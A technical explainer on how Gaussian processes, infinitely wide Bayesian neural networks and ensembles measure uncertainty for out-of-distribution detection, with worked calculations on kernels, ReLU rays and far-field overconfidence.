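Uncertainty follows the data because the kernel has two properties. The prior variance is the same everywhere, so no region starts out more certain than another. The covariance between two function values falls toward zero as their inputs move apart, so a label reduces uncertainty only nearby. The random line f(x) = wx + b has neither property. Its prior variance is 1 + x², and the covariance between its values at 2 and at x is 1 + 2x, which grows with x.

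*Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes Gaussian processes as distance-aware if the kernel is translation-invariant, meaning it depends only on the difference between inputs. This condition guarantees that the prior variance is constant, but not that the covariance falls with distance. For example, the kernel cos(x − x') is translation-invariant, yet a training point at 0 lowers the variance at 2π exactly as much as it does at 0. *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics* (2026) also calls Gaussian processes distance-aware, and adds that this behavior depends on the choice of kernel. Some neural networks have function priors that imitate the squared-exponential kernel, but those with common architectures do not.

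### Sampling inputs from regions of low uncertainty

An OOD benchmark covers only a few kinds of OOD input. D'Angelo and Henning propose generating inputs on which the model is confident and checking whether they resemble the training data. If many do not, the model is confident in regions without training data.

To generate such inputs, they treat σ(f*) as an energy and sample from the distribution

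p̃(x) ∝ exp(−σ(f*(x))/T)

where the temperature T controls how strongly the sampler favors low uncertainty. They use rejection sampling, which proposes inputs at random and accepts each with a probability proportional to p̃. A statistical measure of the discrepancy between two samples could then compare the generated inputs with real ones.

They demonstrated the idea on a regression problem with one input variable, using a kernel that behaves much like the squared-exponential. They split the training data into a left half and a right half and fit a Gaussian process to the left half alone. They then sampled inputs from the regions where this model's uncertainty was low and labeled them with draws from its posterior. A second Gaussian process, trained on these artificial data and the real right half, had a posterior that looked similar to the posterior from training on all the real data. In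 principle, a system could use this method to rehearse an old task while learning a new one. The demonstration is only conceptual, though, because a Gaussian process stores its training data and could have reused the left half.

The results depend on the energy function. D'Angelo and Henning set T = 1 in this demonstration. In the single-point example above, σ(f*) rises from 0.14 at the training point to nearly 1 far away, so p̃ is only about 2.4 times as high at the training point as at a very remote input. If the sampler searched a large region, most of its samples would come from areas far from the training data. Over an unbounded space, p̃ is not a probability distribution, because it never falls toward zero. For the case where σ²(f*) is close to 1 − p(x), D'Angelo and Henning mention a better energy function, −log(1 − σ²(f*)). With T = 1, this makes p̃ proportional to 1 − σ²(f*). In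 the single-point example, the training point is then about 8,100 times as probable as an input three units away.

A model can also pass the check and still be a poor detector. If the length scale is very short, the better energy produces samples that are near-copies of the training inputs, but the model is almost as uncertain about new in-distribution inputs as about OOD ones. Comparing the samples with held-out inputs, and checking that they cover the whole training distribution, would help expose this.

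### The effects of length scale and dimension

The length scale determines which gaps in the data produce high variance. Suppose there are ten training points at −0.25, ten at 0.25, and none between them. With ℓ = 1 and s² = 0.02, the variance at 0 is 0.003, lower than the 0.02 at a single isolated training point. With ℓ = 0.1, it is 0.996, so the model is highly uncertain in the gap. A longer length scale also keeps the variance low farther from the data. Three units from a single training point, the variance is nearly 1 when ℓ = 1 but only 0.10 when ℓ = 10.

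Practitioners usually choose ℓ to suit the labels. *The Kernel Cookbook*, a guide to common kernels, describes ℓ as the length of the wiggles in the function and says that one generally can't extrapolate more than ℓ units from the data. If the labels vary slowly with the input, a long length scale fits them well, even when the training inputs lie in narrow clusters with wide gaps between them. The best length scale for prediction may then be too long for OOD detection. In their two-dimensional experiments, D'Angelo and Henning fixed ℓ at 1, which is short compared with the gaps in their data.

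Density estimation requires the bumps to become narrower as the sample grows. D'Angelo and Henning therefore say the analogy holds in the limit of unlimited data and a length scale that goes to zero. With a fixed length scale, unlimited data can remove uncertainty even where there are no training inputs.

In high dimensions, if the length scale is short, no realistic dataset is large enough to noticeably reduce the variance at typical new in-distribution inputs. For example, if inputs have 784 independent standard normal coordinates, as many as there are pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit, two random draws are typically about 40 units apart, and the distance rarely differs from this by more than a few units. With ℓ = 1, a training point then reduces the variance at a typical new input by about 10⁻⁶⁸¹. The length scale has to be in the tens before the training data have a noticeable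 effect, and a density estimate with kernels that wide blurs most of the distribution's structure.

Euclidean distance may also be a bad measure of novelty. Suppose all possible training inputs lie on a horizontal line in the plane, and the training points are (0, 0) and (2, 0). With ℓ = 1 and s² = 0.02, the variance is 0.36 at (1, 0), which is on the line, and 0.24 at (0, 0.5), which is off the line and therefore OOD. The OOD input has the lower variance because it is closer to a training point. D'Angelo and Henning found this problem in real images, where some OOD images were closer to the training images than some ordinary test images were. They conclude that no length scale could separate the two groups for that training set. The squared-exponential kernel also did not stand out in their image tests.

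With only one training point, the variance increases with distance for every length scale ℓ, so changing ℓ does not change the ranking of inputs. When there are many training points and ℓ is very short, the point nearest to an input dominates the sum, and the detector effectively ranks inputs by their distance to the nearest training point.

Even where the variance depends on density, the dependence can be extremely weak in high dimensions. Among the commonly used kernels covered by the theorem of Pauwels and colleagues, the roughest is exp(−‖x − x'‖), for which the score scales as the density to the power −1/(d + 1), where d is the input dimension. An input with a millionth of the density therefore has a score 1,000 times as high in one dimension, but only 1.8% higher in 784 dimensions. Image datasets are far too small for this limit to describe them accurately, but the calculation shows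 that even a large difference in density may have little effect on the uncertainty.

High dimensionality also undermines the sampling check. With one training point and the better energy function, p̃ is a Gaussian centered on that point, with variance 1/2 in each coordinate when ℓ = 1. In 784 dimensions, almost all of its samples lie about 20 units from the center, where the posterior variance is nearly 1, so the sampler returns inputs about which the model is almost completely uncertain.

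D'Angelo and Henning suggest that a kernel based on similarity between images, rather than Euclidean distance between their pixels, might overcome the problems they found. The variance would then be higher for images less similar to the training images, so detection would depend on whether OOD images are less similar to the training images, under the chosen measure, than new in-distribution images are.

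## Infinitely wide networks and the uncertainty their kernels produce

The squared-exponential kernel makes uncertainty grow with distance from the data because its prior variance is the same everywhere and its covariance falls toward zero as inputs get farther apart. An ordinary neural network's architecture and weight prior also determine a kernel in the limit of infinite width, but for the most common kind of network, that kernel has neither property.

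### Why a wide network becomes a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer of H units:

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(x), where hⱼ(x) = h(uⱼ · x + aⱼ)

Here uⱼ and aⱼ are the incoming weights and the bias of unit j, h is the activation function, and vⱼ is the weight from the unit to the output. Suppose all the weights and biases are independent with mean zero, b has variance σ_b², and each vⱼ has variance σ_w²/H. This is a width-scaled prior, because the variance of the output weights shrinks as the layer gets wider.

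At a fixed input x, the H terms of the sum are independent because each unit has its own weights. They all have the same distribution, with mean zero and variance σ_w² E[h₁(x)²]/H. As H grows, each term's variance shrinks but the total variance stays the same, and the sum approaches a Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

For several inputs at once, each unit contributes a vector with one entry per input. The multivariate version of the theorem then makes the network's outputs at these inputs jointly Gaussian, so the limit is a GP. Its mean is zero. Since the output weights of different units are independent, only the products within a unit contribute to the covariance, so the kernel is

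k(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h₁(x) h₁(x')]

Two outputs covary strongly if a random hidden unit tends to respond strongly to both inputs.

*Priors for Infinite Networks* (Neal, 1994) introduced this limit and showed that some weight priors lead to a sensible function prior as the network grows. With such a prior, a network need not be kept small to avoid overfitting. The scaling is essential because if the variance of each vⱼ stayed fixed, the variance of the sum would grow in proportion to H, and a layer of 10,000 units would typically produce a sum ten times as large as a layer of 100. The output weights also need a finite variance, since very heavy-tailed weights can produce a non-Gaussian limit.

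Williams writes in *Computing with infinite networks* that Neal's argument shows a limiting process exists but does not give the covariance function needed to make predictions with it. Williams calculated this function for certain sigmoid-shaped and Gaussian activation functions. This made it possible to predict with an infinite network using the formulas for GP regression, though the computation time grows as the cube of the number of training points. *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2026) refines the one-hidden-layer result by proving convergence under weaker assumptions.

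### Adding layers

Deeper networks need one more step in the argument because units in the second hidden layer receive inputs from the same first-layer units and are therefore dependent. For example, if the first layer responds strongly to an input, every second-layer unit is likely to have a large value there. This dependence disappears as the first layer's width goes to infinity. The inputs to the second-layer units are uncorrelated because each has its own weights, and they become jointly Gaussian in the limit. Uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent, so the central limit theorem applies again to the sum over second-layer units.

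Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, and Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, extended the limit to any fixed number of layers in this way. The result is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). We can calculate its kernel layer by layer, starting from the inputs, which have d coordinates:

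k⁰(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x')/d

kˡ(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(z) h(z')]

In the second line, z and z' are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their two variances and covariance come from the previous kernel, kˡ⁻¹. For a pair of inputs, each layer needs only these three numbers. The expectation has a closed formula for some activation functions. For others, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), one estimates it by averaging over random draws.

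Similar limits exist for convolutional, recurrent and attention-based networks. Hron and colleagues proved that the exact posterior of a wide network also converges to that of the GP, so the formula for σ²(f*) gives the uncertainty of an infinitely wide BNN without sampling.

### The ReLU kernel

The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). Its kernel has a closed form that Cho and Saul derived in 2009:

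kˡ(x, x') = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(kˡ⁻¹(x, x) kˡ⁻¹(x', x')) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

where cos θ = kˡ⁻¹(x, x')/√(kˡ⁻¹(x, x) kˡ⁻¹(x', x')).

To see what the formula implies, leave out the biases (σ_b² = 0), use one hidden layer, and choose σ_w² so that an input at distance 1 from the origin has prior variance 1. Then θ is the ordinary angle between the two inputs, and

k(x, x') = ‖x‖ ‖x'‖ κ(θ), where κ(θ) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π

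The prior variance k(x, x) is ‖x‖². It is zero at the origin and grows without limit away from it, so even before training, the model's uncertainty is far greater for some inputs than for others. The correlation between two function values is κ(θ), which depends only on the directions of the inputs. It is 1 for inputs in the same direction, about 0.61 at 60 degrees, 0.32 at a right angle, and 0 for opposite directions. It is 0 for opposite directions because a ReLU unit without a bias is active on only one side of a plane through the origin, so no unit is active for both x and −x.

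This kernel is not a function of the distance between inputs. If t is an input of length 1, the covariance between f(t) and f(ct) is c, so it increases as c grows above 1 and ct moves away from t.

### One label fixes a whole ray

The perfect correlation between inputs in the same direction follows from a property of each individual network. For c > 0, max(0, cz) = c max(0, z), so multiplying the input of a bias-free ReLU network by c multiplies every unit's value, and finally the output, by c:

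f(cx) = c f(x)

A network's output at t therefore determines its output everywhere on the ray from the origin through t. If every network in the posterior has nearly the same output at t, their outputs at 3t must also be close, relative to the size of 3t. This holds at any width and for any prior on the weights.

Suppose the only training point is t, with ‖t‖ = 1, and the noise variance is 0.02. The posterior variance at x* is ‖x*‖² (1 − κ(θ)²/1.02), where θ is the angle between x* and t. The last column gives the posterior variance for the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1.

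| Test input | Distance from t | Prior variance, ReLU | Posterior variance, ReLU | Posterior variance, squared-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3t | 2 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Perpendicular to t, length 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| −t | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Perpendicular to t, length 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.64 |

The label at t removes 98% of the prior variance at every point on the ray. The model's uncertainty is therefore much lower at 3t than at the perpendicular input of length 1, even though 3t is farther from the training point.

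Near the origin, the model is nearly certain even without any data. Every input of length 0.1 or less has a posterior variance of at most 0.01, which is below the variance at the training point. If the inputs are images with black pixels set to zero, all bias-free ReLU networks output exactly zero for an entirely black image. A detector based on σ(f*) would rate this image as the most familiar input possible, whatever the training images were.

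Extra layers increase the correlation between the network's outputs in different directions. With the weight variances scaled to keep the prior variance at ‖x‖², the correlation between the outputs at perpendicular inputs is 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two and 0.60 with three. The posterior variance at the perpendicular input of length 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.76 and then 0.64. The correlation tends to 1 as we add layers, so in a very deep network of this kind, a label in one direction removes most of the uncertainty in the others.

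If all inputs have the same length, the prior variance is constant and the correlation falls steadily with distance. The ReLU kernel then behaves more like a distance-based kernel, though with one hidden layer the correlation reaches zero only for inputs on opposite sides of the origin. Rescaling every input to the same length would therefore solve part of the problem, but it would also remove any difference in length that could have revealed a novel input.

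### What biases change

A bias acts like an extra input coordinate with a constant value. The kernel then depends on lengths and angles in a space with one more dimension, where no input lies at the origin and two inputs on the same ray in the original space have slightly different directions.

This largely fixes the example with one training point. D'Angelo and Henning set σ_w² = σ_b² = 1 in their experiments with ReLU networks. For a network with one hidden layer and two input coordinates, these values give a prior variance of 1.5 + ‖x‖²/4. Given a label at t = (1, 0), the posterior variance is 0.02 at t, 0.20 at the origin, 0.40 at (0, 1) and 0.84 at 3t. At these points, the variance now increases with distance from t.

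The repair works only near the origin, because farther out the constant coordinate is small compared with the others. With one training point at (3.5, 0) and another at (8.5, 0), the posterior variance halfway between them, 2.5 units from each, is 0.012, which is lower than the 0.019 and 0.020 at the training points. The networks are so nearly linear along this stretch that their value at the halfway point is close to the average of their values at the training points, and averaging halves the noise variance. With the squared-exponential kernel, the variance at the halfway point is above 0.99.

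### Experiments with two clusters and two rings

D'Angelo and Henning tested these kernels on the same two clusters and two rings they used for the squared-exponential kernel, with the same noise variance. They centered the clusters at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), with variance 0.5 in each coordinate. They then calculated the exact posterior for infinitely wide networks with ReLU, tanh and error-function (erf) units. The error function is an S-shaped curve much like tanh, but its kernel has a closed formula. For tanh, they estimated the kernel from 100,000 random draws. The same method gave consistent results for ReLU and erf networks, where the exact answer is known.

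All the networks fit the training task well, with posterior means that matched the correct labels near the data. Their uncertainty elsewhere differed greatly and never followed the density of the training inputs. The ReLU network's uncertainty was visibly less suited to OOD detection than the squared-exponential kernel's. D'Angelo and Henning also plotted the kernel values for pairs of training points against the distance between the points. The values did not fall steadily with distance, so the comparison with density estimation fails for these kernels.

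In a simplified calculation, ten labels at each cluster's center replace the cluster, and the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. At the origin, midway between the clusters, the labels reduce the variance from 1.5 under the prior to 0.35 under the posterior. With the squared-exponential kernel, they would reduce the variance there by less than 0.1%. Far from the data, the ReLU network's uncertainty is high mainly because the prior variance is so large. At (6, 6), the prior variance is 19.5, and the labels remove 86% of it but still leave 2.7.

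A roughly constant prior variance is not enough to detect out-of-distribution inputs, as the erf kernel shows. With the same settings and one hidden layer, its prior variance is about 1.46 at the origin and never exceeds 2. But erf units saturate, so a unit that outputs nearly 1 at one point also outputs nearly 1 farther out in the same direction. A single label at (2, 2) therefore lowers the variance from 2 to 0.44 at inputs arbitrarily far away in that direction. Part of this reduction comes from the output bias, which shifts the function by the same amount everywhere.

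The two rings are a harder problem. The inner ring lies between radii 3 and 4 and the outer one between radii 8 and 9, so the empty center and the gap between the rings are both outside the support of the training distribution. A ReLU network's uncertainty stayed low in both places. Among the models compared, only the squared-exponential kernel and a network of radial basis functions, which respond to the distance from a center, had uncertainty that could be used to detect inputs there.

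As the calculation along a ray shows, training points on the inner and outer rings that lie in about the same direction tightly constrain the function between them. In the space with the extra bias coordinate, the gap from radius 4 to radius 8 spans only about 9 degrees. Even if all 50 training points were spread evenly around the outer ring, neighbors would be about 7 degrees apart. Since the ReLU kernel measures similarity by angle, moving an input across the gap takes it hardly farther from the training data than moving it between neighboring training points on the outer ring.

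The center is a less clear-cut case. Suppose 25 training points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 3.5. The variance at the origin falls from 1.5 to 0.39 with one hidden layer, and from 1.75 to 0.28 with two. The training labels therefore remove most of the uncertainty at the origin, even though it is 3.5 units from every training point, and adding the outer ring can only remove more. But 0.39 is still about 20 times the noise variance, which is an upper limit on the variance at a training input, so a detector that only ranks inputs might still separate the center from the rings in this simplified case. D'Angelo and Henning judged these results from plots, in which the very high uncertainty outside the rings can make a moderate value look low.

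### Sampling finite networks

For finite networks, D'Angelo and Henning ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with five parallel chains of 5,000 steps, discarded a burn-in of 1,000 steps, and collected 1,000 samples in total. Each step moved the simulated particle 50 times, with movements of size 0.001 for hidden layers of 5 units and 0.0001 for layers of 100 units. On both the clusters and the rings, the uncertainty of finite networks resembled that of the corresponding infinite ones, even at moderate widths. Henning and colleagues had reported the same agreement for ReLU networks in their workshop paper.

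The step sizes limit what the wider runs can show. If the random push has variance 1 for each weight, the usual default, a step at width 100 moves a weight by about 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005. Over 5,000 steps in random directions, this adds up to roughly 0.35. The biases have a prior standard deviation of 1, so a chain may have covered only a small part of the plausible range. At width 5 the distance is about 3.5, which is ample. The wider runs resemble the exact infinite-width result, which is some reassurance, but they could partly reflect where the chains started.

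D'Angelo and Henning also treated the two clusters as a classification problem, with a logistic likelihood that turns the output into a class probability. This ReLU network had only five hidden units, so the concern about short steps is less serious. Its samples agreed closely in parts of the plane without training data, whether disagreement was measured on the logits or on the probabilities. The uncertainty of networks with cosine or radial-basis units again followed the data better. The low ReLU uncertainty therefore doesn't occur only when class labels are treated as numbers. However, there is no exact formula to check these runs against.

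Another experiment shows that the prior's effect can be hard to separate from the sampler's. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units to a curve with one input variable. They trained on 370 points from the middle of the input range and tested on 130 points outside it. As the networks got wider, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo became more overconfident outside the training range, until its intervals contained almost none of the true values.

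The samples were also too confident within the training range, and Sheinkman and Wade suggest that poor exploration of the posterior could be responsible. This result may therefore not be further evidence against the posterior itself. The true posterior approaches that of the NNGP as width grows, so comparing the widest networks with the exact NNGP calculation would show how much of the overconfidence came from the sampler.

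### How finite networks depart from the limit

A finite network differs from its Gaussian process even when the sampling is perfect. If we fix the hidden units and let only the output weights and output bias vary under a Gaussian prior, the network is exactly a GP with kernel

σ_b² + (σ_w²/H) Σⱼ hⱼ(x) hⱼ(x')

This kernel depends on the random hidden units, so the function prior of a finite network is a mixture of GPs with different kernels. As the width goes to infinity, the average over units converges to its expected value, so there is only one kernel.

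Mixing Gaussians with different variances produces heavier tails than a single Gaussian has, so extreme outputs are more common. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, worked out the exact distribution of the output at one input for bias-free ReLU networks with Gaussian weights. Its kurtosis, which is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, is

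3 ((m + 5)/m)^(L − 1)

for a network with L − 1 hidden layers of m units each. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3. For one hidden layer, the formula gives 6 at a width of 5 and 3.15 at a width of 100. For two hidden layers, it gives 12 and 3.31. With five units in one layer, there is also a 1 in 32 chance that every unit is inactive at a given input, in which case the output is exactly zero.

Depth counteracts width in this formula, so if the number of layers grows in proportion to the width, the kurtosis does not return to 3 however large the network becomes. Noci and colleagues found a clear departure from the Gaussian as they increased the depth of a width-100 network toward 50 layers. The NNGP is thus a good guide to networks much wider than they are deep. Even so, networks with very few units gave uncertainty plots similar to those of the limit. Heavy tails at single inputs do not by themselves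 change which inputs covary, and the ray property, for instance, holds at every width.

The random kernel also allows a finite network to learn features. Labels that are probable under some kernels and improbable under others shift the posterior toward the former. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, describe this shift as a trade-off. Write κ_D for a candidate kernel's matrix of values among the training inputs and y for the vector of labels. The posterior favors a kernel for which the sum of two costs is small. One cost measures how rarely random hidden units would produce the kernel, and the other is

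½ yᵀ (κ_D + I)⁻¹ y

which is low when the labels look typical for that kernel. They prove that the preferred kernel differs from the NNGP kernel whenever the labels are not all zero.

In Papagiannouli and colleagues' theorem, the likelihood sharpens in proportion to the width, so the data keep their influence as the network grows. With an ordinary fixed likelihood, the labels' influence on the kernel vanishes at infinite width. The theorem therefore describes a different limit from the one D'Angelo and Henning use for their exact calculations, though Papagiannouli and colleagues report that its predictions match networks of moderate width in numerical experiments.

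Feature learning makes σ(f*) depend on the labels as well as the training inputs, which cannot happen in GP regression with a fixed kernel. This could help or harm OOD detection. If the labels depend on only one of two input coordinates, a network that learns to ignore the other will make better predictions, but its uncertainty will not rise for inputs that are unusual only in the ignored coordinate.

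Ariosto (2024) points out in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* that the GP limit keeps the training set fixed while the width grows, whereas practical networks often have about as many training examples as units in a layer. When both grow together, Ariosto finds a link to Student's t-processes, which resemble GPs with heavier tails. After conditioning on data, the variance of such a process is that of a GP with the same kernel, multiplied by a factor that depends on the labels but is the same for all inputs. This factor would change the size of the uncertainty but not how a detector ranks inputs, so the AUROC would stay the same.

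### Ensembles trained by gradient descent

Deep ensembles also have an infinite-width limit, but it is a different Gaussian process. Training every weight by gradient descent introduces a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a small training step that changes the output at x' also changes the output at x:

Θ(x, x') = Σ_w (∂f(x)/∂w) (∂f(x')/∂w)

The sum runs over all the weights. In the wide limit, with suitable scaling, Θ stays constant during training. Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle (2022), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks*, review what follows for regression with squared error. A network that starts as the random function f₀ and trains until it fits the labels ends as

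f(x*) = f₀(x*) + Θ(x*, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The starting function f₀ is a draw from the NNGP. The final function depends linearly on f₀, so the trained ensemble is also a GP. However, its covariance mixes the two kernels and does not correspond to a proper Bayesian posterior. If we instead train only the last layer and keep the random hidden layers fixed, the final functions are draws from the NNGP posterior.

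Without label noise, the fully trained ensemble is always at least as uncertain as the NNGP posterior. In both cases, the variance is the expected squared error of a linear prediction of the random value f₀(x*) from the values of f₀ at the training inputs. The NNGP posterior uses the prediction weights that minimize this error, while the ensemble uses weights derived from the NTK.

The difference is small in the ray example. For a bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer and one noise-free label, the variance at the perpendicular input of length 1 is 0.90 under the NNGP posterior and 0.92 for the ensemble. Both variances are zero everywhere on the ray through the training point. Training an ensemble instead of sampling the posterior does not avoid this failure, because each ensemble member also satisfies f(cx) = c f(x).

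Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) extend this analysis to classifiers in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*. Ordinary training on class labels pushes the logits toward infinity, so the NTK does not stay constant. They prove that penalizing the weights for moving away from their starting values keeps it constant. They then compare a Gaussian approximation of the ensemble with an approximate Bayesian posterior that uses the NTK as its prior kernel. When the ensemble's starting functions have the NTK as their covariance, the Gaussian approximation is no more uncertain than the approximate posterior at any input.

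## Confidence very far from the training data in ReLU networks

Far from the origin, the function prior of a ReLU network has a very large variance, so plausible networks can give very different outputs for the same input. A classifier may still be confident there, because its average logit usually grows with distance too, and the predicted probability depends on how that average compares with the spread of logits across networks. Several theorems describe how the two compare as an input moves infinitely far from the data.

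### Why a single network becomes certain

As long as no unit in a ReLU network switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own linear function. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that every ray from the origin eventually enters one of these regions and stays there. This is because the regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it, and there are only finitely many regions to enter.

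In this last region, each class's logit is a constant plus a slope times the distance r. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others grows without limit, so that class's probability tends to 1. For example, if three classes have slopes of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 and constants of zero, the first class has a probability of 0.88 at r = 10 and 0.99995 at r = 50, whatever the inputs along the ray look like.

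The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical linear functions (apart from the constant) in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. It fails, for example, if every hidden unit switches off along the ray, which leaves the output constant. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) shows that, under a similar condition, it is enough for one input coordinate to grow, such as a single measurement in a patient's record.

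Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, does not prevent this. It divides every logit by a constant T. With T = 10, the network reaches the same confidence ten times as far out (if the constant terms in the logits are zero), but the limit is still 1.

### Averaging over a Gaussian distribution of weights

Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns a single network, such as a MAP estimate. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, study what changes when the weights have a Gaussian distribution. They approximate the output as linear in the weights near their mean, which makes the logit of a two-class network Gaussian at any input, with mean m and variance v.

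The predicted probability is the average of the logistic function over this Gaussian. The average has no exact formula, but the logistic function at f is close to Φ(f√(π/8)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The average of this second function over a Gaussian is exactly Φ(m√(π/8)/√(1 + (π/8)v)). Converting back to the logistic function gives a predicted probability of about 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where

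z = m/√(1 + (π/8)v)

In the last region along a ray, m grows in proportion to r. A change in the weights alters the slope of the linear function, which alters the output by an amount proportional to r, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to r and the variance in proportion to r². If the mean is ar and the standard deviation is br, then for large r the 1 under the square root hardly matters, and

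z → a/(b√(π/8)) ≈ 1.6 a/b

With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 per unit of distance, the limit of z is 3.19 and the confidence tends to about 0.96. If the standard deviation is 4 instead, the confidence tends to about 0.69.

Far from the training data, almost every network drawn from the distribution gives one class a probability near 1. The averaged probability of a class in these limits is therefore the share of networks that give it the higher probability. For a Gaussian logit this share is Φ(a/b), which is 0.977 in the first example and 0.691 in the second, close to the values from the formula.

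The same reasoning extends to the exact posterior, if we leave aside networks whose hidden units all switch off. With a Gaussian weight prior and a logistic likelihood, every region of weight space has some posterior probability. Some networks therefore predict each class, and the limiting confidence is below 1, though it can be extremely close to 1. In a bias-free network, f(cx) = c f(x) for c > 0, so the output never changes sign along a ray from the origin. If 99.9% of networks sampled from the posterior classify a training input correctly, the confidence along the ray through that input tends to 0.999.

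Kristiadi and colleagues' general bound can also be very weak. It holds even if only the last layer's weights have a distribution and the earlier layers are fixed. The limit of z is then at most the length of the mean weight vector divided by √((π/8)λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If the mean vector has length 5 and λ is 0.01, the bound on the confidence is about 10⁻³⁵ below 1.

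The last-layer result matters in practice because a full covariance matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries. The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still lists restricting the distribution to part of the network as one heuristic for shrinking this matrix.

### Experiments with scaled noise

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the idea with Laplace approximations, which are Gaussians centered on the MAP estimate, with a covariance derived from the curvature of the log posterior there. A larger prior variance widens the Gaussian and lowers confidence on all inputs, including familiar ones. They therefore chose a prior variance that kept confidence high on held-out images and low on images of uniform noise. Their most distant test inputs were also noise images, with pixel values multiplied by 100 or 2,000, so the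 tuning had already favored low confidence on inputs of this general kind.

With MAP weights, a classifier of two easily confused digits from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, had an AUROC of 0.002 for detecting noise scaled by 100, meaning it was more confident about the noise than about almost every digit image. Using a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights raised the AUROC to 0.996.

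The results with more classes were mixed. On noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer method had a mean confidence of 0.17 and an AUROC of 1.00 for a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier, but a mean confidence of 0.999 and an AUROC of 0.10 for the MNIST classifier, which also had ten classes. On the same MNIST task, a Gaussian over all layers reached an AUROC of 0.54 when it ignored correlations between weights and 0.97 when it kept some of them. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that all the Bayesian methods do well this far from the training data, but their MNIST results contradict this.

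The gains were much smaller on real images at their ordinary scale. The last-layer method raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC for detecting SVHN house numbers from 0.958 to 0.964.

### Variance that grows as the cube of distance

The confidence in these examples stays above one half because the mean and the standard deviation of the logit grow at the same rate. In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) make the standard deviation grow faster.

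For one input variable, they use features of the form max(0, x − c), each with a kink at its own position c. The kinks are evenly spaced from zero outward, and each feature has an independent Gaussian weight whose variance is τ² times the spacing. As the spacing shrinks to zero, the variance of the weighted sum at a positive x becomes

τ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = τ²x³/3

As x increases, the features that are already active get larger, which by itself would make the variance grow as x². But x also passes more kinks, so the number of active features grows in proportion to x, and the variance grows as x³. Mirror-image features cover negative inputs. With several input coordinates, the method averages the variance over them.

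Kristiadi and colleagues add a random function with this distribution to the output of a BNN that has already been trained. The mean logit stays the same, but the logit's standard deviation now grows as r^1.5. So z shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, and the confidence tends to one half. Using the same kind of approximations as before, they prove that the confidence tends to 1/C with C classes.

The table gives the confidence from the formula for z when the mean logit is 2r. The last column adds the cubic term with τ² = 1 to a network whose standard deviation is r.

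| Distance r | Single network | Standard deviation r | Standard deviation 4r | Variance r² + r³/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

With the cubic term, the confidence rises to about 0.89 between distances of 2 and 3, then falls slowly. A larger τ² would make it fall sooner.

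The usual infinitely wide ReLU network also has infinitely many features, but its prior variance grows only as the square of distance because its kinks are distributed differently. In a standard network with one input variable, the unit max(0, ux + a) has its kink at −a/u. If u and a are independent standard normal variables, about 94% of the kinks lie within a distance of 10 from the origin. Those farther out mostly belong to units with a small u, which respond weakly. These distant units contribute only about 0.04% of the expected total of u², so the units that an input newly activates beyond that distance add little to the output.

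The cubic construction instead gives every stretch of the line equal weight, so the total variance of the feature weights grows without bound as the line gets longer. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of ordinary BNNs to their finite number of features. This explanation is incomplete because, as they note, the usual ReLU kernel does not produce cubic growth either.

### Bounded inputs and gaps between clusters

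These limits apply to inputs that can be arbitrarily far from the data. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Doubling the brightness of a uniform mid-gray image already makes every pixel white. The noise images scaled by 100 or 2,000 have pixel values outside this range, so they are not valid images.

The theorems also do not constrain uncertainty in a gap between clusters of training data, and the cubic term does not help there. For example, with clusters at −0.5 and 0.5 and τ² = 1, the cubic term adds a variance of only 0.04 at the clusters and zero halfway between them.

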